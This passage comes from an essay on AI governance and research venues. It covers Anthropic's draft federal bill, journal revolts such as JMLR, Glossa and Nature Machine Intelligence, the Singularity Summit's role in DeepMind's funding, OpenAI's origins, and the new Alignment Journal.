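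OpenAI's proposals have a similar imbalance. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that OpenAI's framework gives far more detail on overriding state law than on measurement methods, thresholds or the institutions that would carry out assessments.

A weak federal statute of this kind can forestall stronger rules more effectively than a voluntary code. In the simplified model, a code reduces what a new law would add. A statute that overrides the states also makes campaigning harder, because a campaign that could have won in Illinois now has to win in Congress. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could never have set standards for evaluators or defined what counts as a safe model, so Congress would have had to act again each time the technology made the law outdated. Federal legislators could avoid much of this by setting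 a minimum and letting states demand more.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's dealings with the federal government, said the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He said the text translated Anthropic's published proposals into legislative language but didn't include everything the company would like to see in law (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, 2026). Amodei later said he hadn't read the text and that his team had gone beyond its task (EconoTimes, *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, 2026).

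The episode bears on one of the main arguments for founding a careful frontier lab, that lawmakers in Washington listen to the labs that lead the field. Some congressional offices did ask Anthropic for this text, but many AI safety advocates considered the bill it offered weaker than the one two legislators had already written. Anthropic agreed to change the draft only after a leak let outsiders read it.

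## Competing research venues: journals, conferences and the AI safety field

Legislators can make a strict standard compulsory, but nobody can make researchers submit to a better journal, so a new journal has to attract authors while the older ones keep accepting papers. In three well-known fights of this kind, the challengers mostly wanted journals that were free to read. They weren't trying to keep out unsound or hazardous work, so their experience is only indirect evidence about a founder who wants to be more careful than a rival.

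### Three revolts against publishers

Leslie Pack Kaelbling, a computer scientist at MIT, founded the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR) in the spring of 2000 and made its papers free online. The publisher Kluwer owned the field's leading journal, *Machine Learning*. In October 2001, *Leading ML researchers issue statement of support for JMLR* (Jordan 2001) announced that forty members of *Machine Learning*'s editorial board had resigned. They objected that Kluwer restricted access to papers that could by then circulate easily on the internet. Their letter, as posted by Harnad in *Entire Editoral Board Resigns En Masse*, gives the yearly fee for an institution as $1,050. Kluwer (2001) replied that its journal had unequalled prestige, published over 1,300 pages a year and rejected more than 55 percent of submissions.

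The new competitor, JMLR, may have influenced Kluwer. According to Wikipedia's *Machine Learning (journal)*, Kluwer let authors post their reviewed papers online after the resignations. But five days after the resignation letter, Holte (2001) replied for the journal in *Response to Machine Learning journal board resignation* that access had already improved dramatically over the previous 12 months. JMLR existed throughout those months, so Kluwer could have been responding to it, or else to the general spread of free papers online.

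In the autumn of 2015 all six editors and all 31 board members of *Lingua*, a leading linguistics journal, resigned because its publisher, Elsevier, wouldn't make it free to read (UC San Diego Library, 2015). Their contracts barred them from competing until January, when they started *Glossa*. Elsevier appointed new editors and kept *Lingua* going, but many linguists tried to deprive it of papers and reviewers. In the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee's *Statement of Support for Glossa*, for example, members of one department pledged not to submit to *Lingua* or review for it.

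In the third case, in 2018, Springer Nature announced *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a journal that would charge for access in a field where most publications were free. Researchers signed a statement promising not to submit to it, review for it or edit it. Retraction Watch's *Thousands boycott new Nature journal about machine learning* (2018) quotes their objection to the journal becoming an "outlet of record" for the field. About 3,000 people had signed by mid-May, according to *Why are AI Researchers Boycotting a New Nature Journal* (Price, 2018). Springer Nature launched the journal on schedule in January 2019.

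A journal's impact factor is the average number of times that researchers cite its recent papers in a year.

| Title under attack | Who opposed it | Free alternative | Impact factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Machine Learning* | 40 board members | JMLR, already running | 2.8, against about 4.1 for JMLR (2018) |
| *Lingua* | 6 editors and 31 board members | *Glossa*, new | about 1, against 0.8 for *Glossa* (2024) |
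| *Nature Machine Intelligence* | about 3,000 researchers | existing conferences and journals | about 19 (2023) |

All four journals are still publishing. *JMLR* overtook *Machine Learning* in citations, but *Machine Learning* has also grown, and its annual volumes now run to several thousand pages. *Glossa* took *Lingua*'s former editors and much of the goodwill in linguistics, but it has not clearly overtaken *Lingua* in citations. Linguistics papers often attract citations slowly, though, and a two-year measure misses many of them.

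The boycott aimed to keep *Nature Machine Intelligence* from becoming the field's outlet of record, not to stop the journal altogether. It achieved that narrower aim, although the numbers in the last row make it look like a complete failure. The journal publishes many papers that apply AI to biology, chemistry and medicine, while machine-learning researchers still mostly publish at conferences. The largest of these, NeurIPS, received more than 21,000 submissions in 2025. The journal might not have become the outlet of record even without the boycott, because the conferences already filled that role.

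### Why a title survives without its editors

According to JournalMetrics, publishers almost never close a journal after its board leaves, because the journal keeps its name, citation history and ranking. The impact factor formula gives the publisher time to find new editors. A journal's impact factor for a given year is the number of citations that year to its papers from the previous two years, divided by the number of those papers. After the resignations at *Lingua*, the calculation was roughly as follows.

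| Impact factor for | Papers counted | *Lingua* | *Glossa* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2014–2015 | old editors' choices | no papers yet |
| 2017 | 2015–2016 | about half or more from the old editors | one year of papers |
| 2018 | 2016–2017 | mostly new editors' choices | two years of papers |

The 2018 figures came out in mid-2019, so for more than three years anyone who judged *Lingua* by its impact factor was judging mainly the work of people who had left.

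Authors who dislike the publisher may still need the title. Suppose the old journal has 10 more points of prestige than the new one, and an author gets 5 points of satisfaction from supporting the new one. Let w be how much the author's career depends on prestige. The author switches when

**5 > w × 10**

A professor with a secure job (w = 0.2) switches, but a young researcher looking for work (w = 1) doesn't. If enough professors move to shrink the gap to 4 points, the young researcher follows. A revolt by senior people can therefore succeed, but only if they bring their best papers as well as their reputations. Gavaghan's *The future's bright, the future's online* describes the *Machine Learning* board as putting its academic seniority behind JMLR. It also helped JMLR that researchers in its field could earn a reputation at conferences.

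Times Higher Education's *Machine learning scientists protest as Nature moves into field* (2018) reports that during the boycott Springer Nature was telling investors that its brand and impact factors let it charge "premium" prices. Losing one editorial board has not made Elsevier change enough to avoid losing others. Nearly all the editors of its *Journal of Human Evolution* resigned together in December 2024, and open-access.network's *Resignation from the Journal of Human Evolution* links this and other disputes to growing tension between academics and publishers.

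Leaving to start a better venue can also make the old one worse. Language Log's *More Zombie Lingua shenanigans* claims that *Lingua* obviously lowered its standards after the old editors left. The post was written by people campaigning for *Glossa*, and Elsevier's side said that submissions had increased, which could be true even if standards had fallen. But the mechanism is plausible. The careful people leave and the place they criticised carries on without them, as happened when Jan Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic.

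These cases are famous because editors or researchers revolted in public. A good journal that quietly persuaded a publisher not to start a bad one would leave no public record, so these three cases can't show how often better venues displace worse ones. Based on earlier revolts, APLU's *Leveraging 'Lingua'* predicted in 2015 that *Glossa* would struggle to turn popularity into editorial success.

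### The Singularity Summit and DeepMind

A venue can also give prestige to work that its organisers fear. The Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ran an annual conference called the Singularity Summit from 2006 to 2012. Eliezer Yudkowsky had co-founded the institute in 2000 to build advanced AI quickly, then concluded that such AI would be dangerous by default. At the time, few scientists would say publicly that they wanted to build AGI, and the Summit gave those who did an audience that took the idea seriously.

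Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke at the Summit in San Francisco in August 2010. They registered DeepMind in London a few weeks later, and Thiel's venture fund became its first major investor. Conference programmes and company records document these events.

Accounts of how the deal happened rely on memory. Hassabis has said in interviews that he spent a long time planning how to get Thiel's attention, opened by talking about chess, which Thiel plays well, and pitched the company at a later meeting. Cade Metz, a New York Times reporter, wrote in 2021 that Yudkowsky introduced the founders to Thiel at Thiel's house. Both accounts could be accurate. In both, the institute gave the founders the occasion to meet Thiel, but Metz's gives the safety field more responsibility because the institute's co-founder also vouched for them.

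DeepMind would probably have found money eventually, because technology companies were competing to buy AI teams soon after neural networks did very well at recognising images in 2012. If the founders had not met Thiel in 2010, they might have started a year or two later, or with less freedom to pursue their scientific aims. If that guess is right, the Summit did more to speed DeepMind up than to make it possible.

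### Books, a conference and OpenAI's founders

Written records from 2014 and 2015 link OpenAI's founders quite firmly to the safety literature. In August 2014 Elon Musk recommended *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about the dangers of AI, and tweeted that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The following January, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on catastrophic risks, held a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico. Musk, Ilya Sutskever and all three of DeepMind's founders are named in the group photograph. Musk then gave the institute $10 million for safety research.

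In two blog posts in early 2015, Sam Altman recommended Bostrom's book and called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. He thanked Dario Amodei and Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for reading drafts. Less than three months later, he emailed Musk to propose a lab.

The founders had absorbed the warnings before they started OpenAI, but that doesn't prove the warnings led them to start it. Musk had also invested in DeepMind and argued about AI with Larry Page, and Altman's email was about Google, not Bostrom. *Superintelligence* doesn't tell its readers to found a company. The founders came to that idea themselves by combining the book's claim that AI could be catastrophic with their own belief that nobody could stop it.

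Altman gave a much stronger account on Twitter in 2023, writing that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, had helped DeepMind get funded and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky had warned for years that AGI could kill everyone, so Altman may have enjoyed crediting him with hastening it. The claim about DeepMind matches other evidence, but the claim about OpenAI rests mainly on Altman's word.

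It's also easy to overrate these gatherings if we look only at the labs that succeeded. Hundreds of people went to each Summit, and most of them never founded an AI company. Other founders got into the field without going to such gatherings. The Summit was unusual because it put people with an unfashionable idea in the same building as an investor willing to fund it, when such investors were scarce. A safety conference held today would do little to help AI companies raise money.

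### Trained people and the case for the venues

Safety programmes now provide the labs with staff as well as ideas. Since 2021, the best known, MATS, has paired trainees with experienced researchers, including some at frontier labs. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all hired its alumni. In a MATS alumni survey published in 2024, 78 percent of respondents were working on alignment and about 1 percent on making AI more capable. However, fewer than half of the alumni responded, and those working on capabilities had the least reason to reply.

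Researchers' job titles don't determine what their work does. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential method for training AI on people's judgements of its behaviour. They saw it as a step towards alignment, and OpenAI later used a version to turn a raw language model into ChatGPT. Christiano has argued that the work was still worthwhile, partly because companies would soon have developed similar methods anyway. This replacement argument is fairly persuasive, since any company selling a chatbot needs it to follow instructions.

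Defenders of the safety field can reply more broadly that without its books, conferences and programmes, people would probably still have built large language models, but the labs would have had fewer staff who knew how a model might deceive its trainers. The first Responsible Scaling Policy drew on ideas from a nonprofit that Christiano had founded. Victoria Krakovna, who helped found the Future of Life Institute, went to DeepMind to work on safety. If the field caused DeepMind to be founded a year or two earlier but also made several labs noticeably more careful for the next fifteen years, it may have done more good than harm.

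That reply is strongest for research that everyone can use and weaker for people whose work stays inside a company. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that DeepMind and OpenAI began restricting what staff could publish around 2022. A former OpenAI employee recalled that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers and commented mostly on how the work would look, not on whether it was right. A trainee who joins such a lab may make one company safer while contributing less to the public research they learned from.

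### New venues for alignment research

The most ambitious recent venue is the *Alignment Journal*, which opened to all submissions on October 22, 2026 (MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues, *The Alignment Journal*, 2026). Its managing editors, Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel, had written in *An Alignment Journal* (2026) that existing venues left gaps, especially for theoretical work that needs closer checking than a blog post gets but doesn't suit a machine-learning conference. *An Alignment Journal: Features and Policies* adds that conferences put too much weight on short-term capabilities and that no venue could claim to be the field's "canonical destination".

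These are reasons to fill a gap, and the editors don't say that a worse journal would otherwise have filled it. A weak venue arguably existed already. A commenter on an earlier proposal, *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment*, described researchers sending papers to an AGI venue when they couldn't get them into "a real conference". The new journal doesn't prevent this, but its editors hope to attract better work by paying for better reviews. One proposed scale would pay $600 for an ordinary review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, and $1,500 for an excellent one, delivered two weeks early with a published summary for readers. The editors had tried smaller payments at ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference.

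The *Alignment Journal* does compete directly with other venues in one respect, because authors can't publish the same paper in another journal or conference, although they must post a free preprint. The venues that lose papers to it are likely to be respectable too. In its *Team Discussion* (2026), The Unjournal, a project that evaluates research without publishing it, asked whether it should cover more technical AI safety without duplicating the *Alignment Journal*. If it stays out, the first sign of displacement will be that one well-meaning organisation made room for another. An older proposal, *Open Access AI Safety Journal*, listed a different drawback, which is that editing and reviewing take up the time of people who could be doing research.

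The Alignment Journal might make dangerous work more respectable. According to *The Alignment Journal: Organization, Personnel, and Scope*, its editors will reject benchmark papers without review, along with tests of a model's abilities that offer no theoretical advance. That limits the risk, but the editors will screen only for demonstrable, immediate harms and won't try to judge a paper's long-term effect on the world. They could therefore publish a theory of how agents learn that might help somebody build a more capable one.

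A more likely problem is that the journal's prestige will help the labs look careful. Six of its seven advisers work or have worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, which is hard to avoid when those companies employ so many of the field's experts. The journal's first-year money came from philanthropic funds, not from the labs. A commenter asked what would happen if labs offered support in the hope of making tests of AI capabilities more prestigious. An editor replied that the risk of bias would probably outweigh the benefit of the money, but was more open to personal donations from lab employees.

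MacKinlay and Riedel also wrote in advance that the *Alignment Journal* would continue only if researchers responded well and the editorial board still believed it did good that wouldn't happen otherwise. A journal has less to lose by making that promise than a lab does. If the *Alignment Journal* closed, the papers it had accepted would stay online, and no investor would lose anything.
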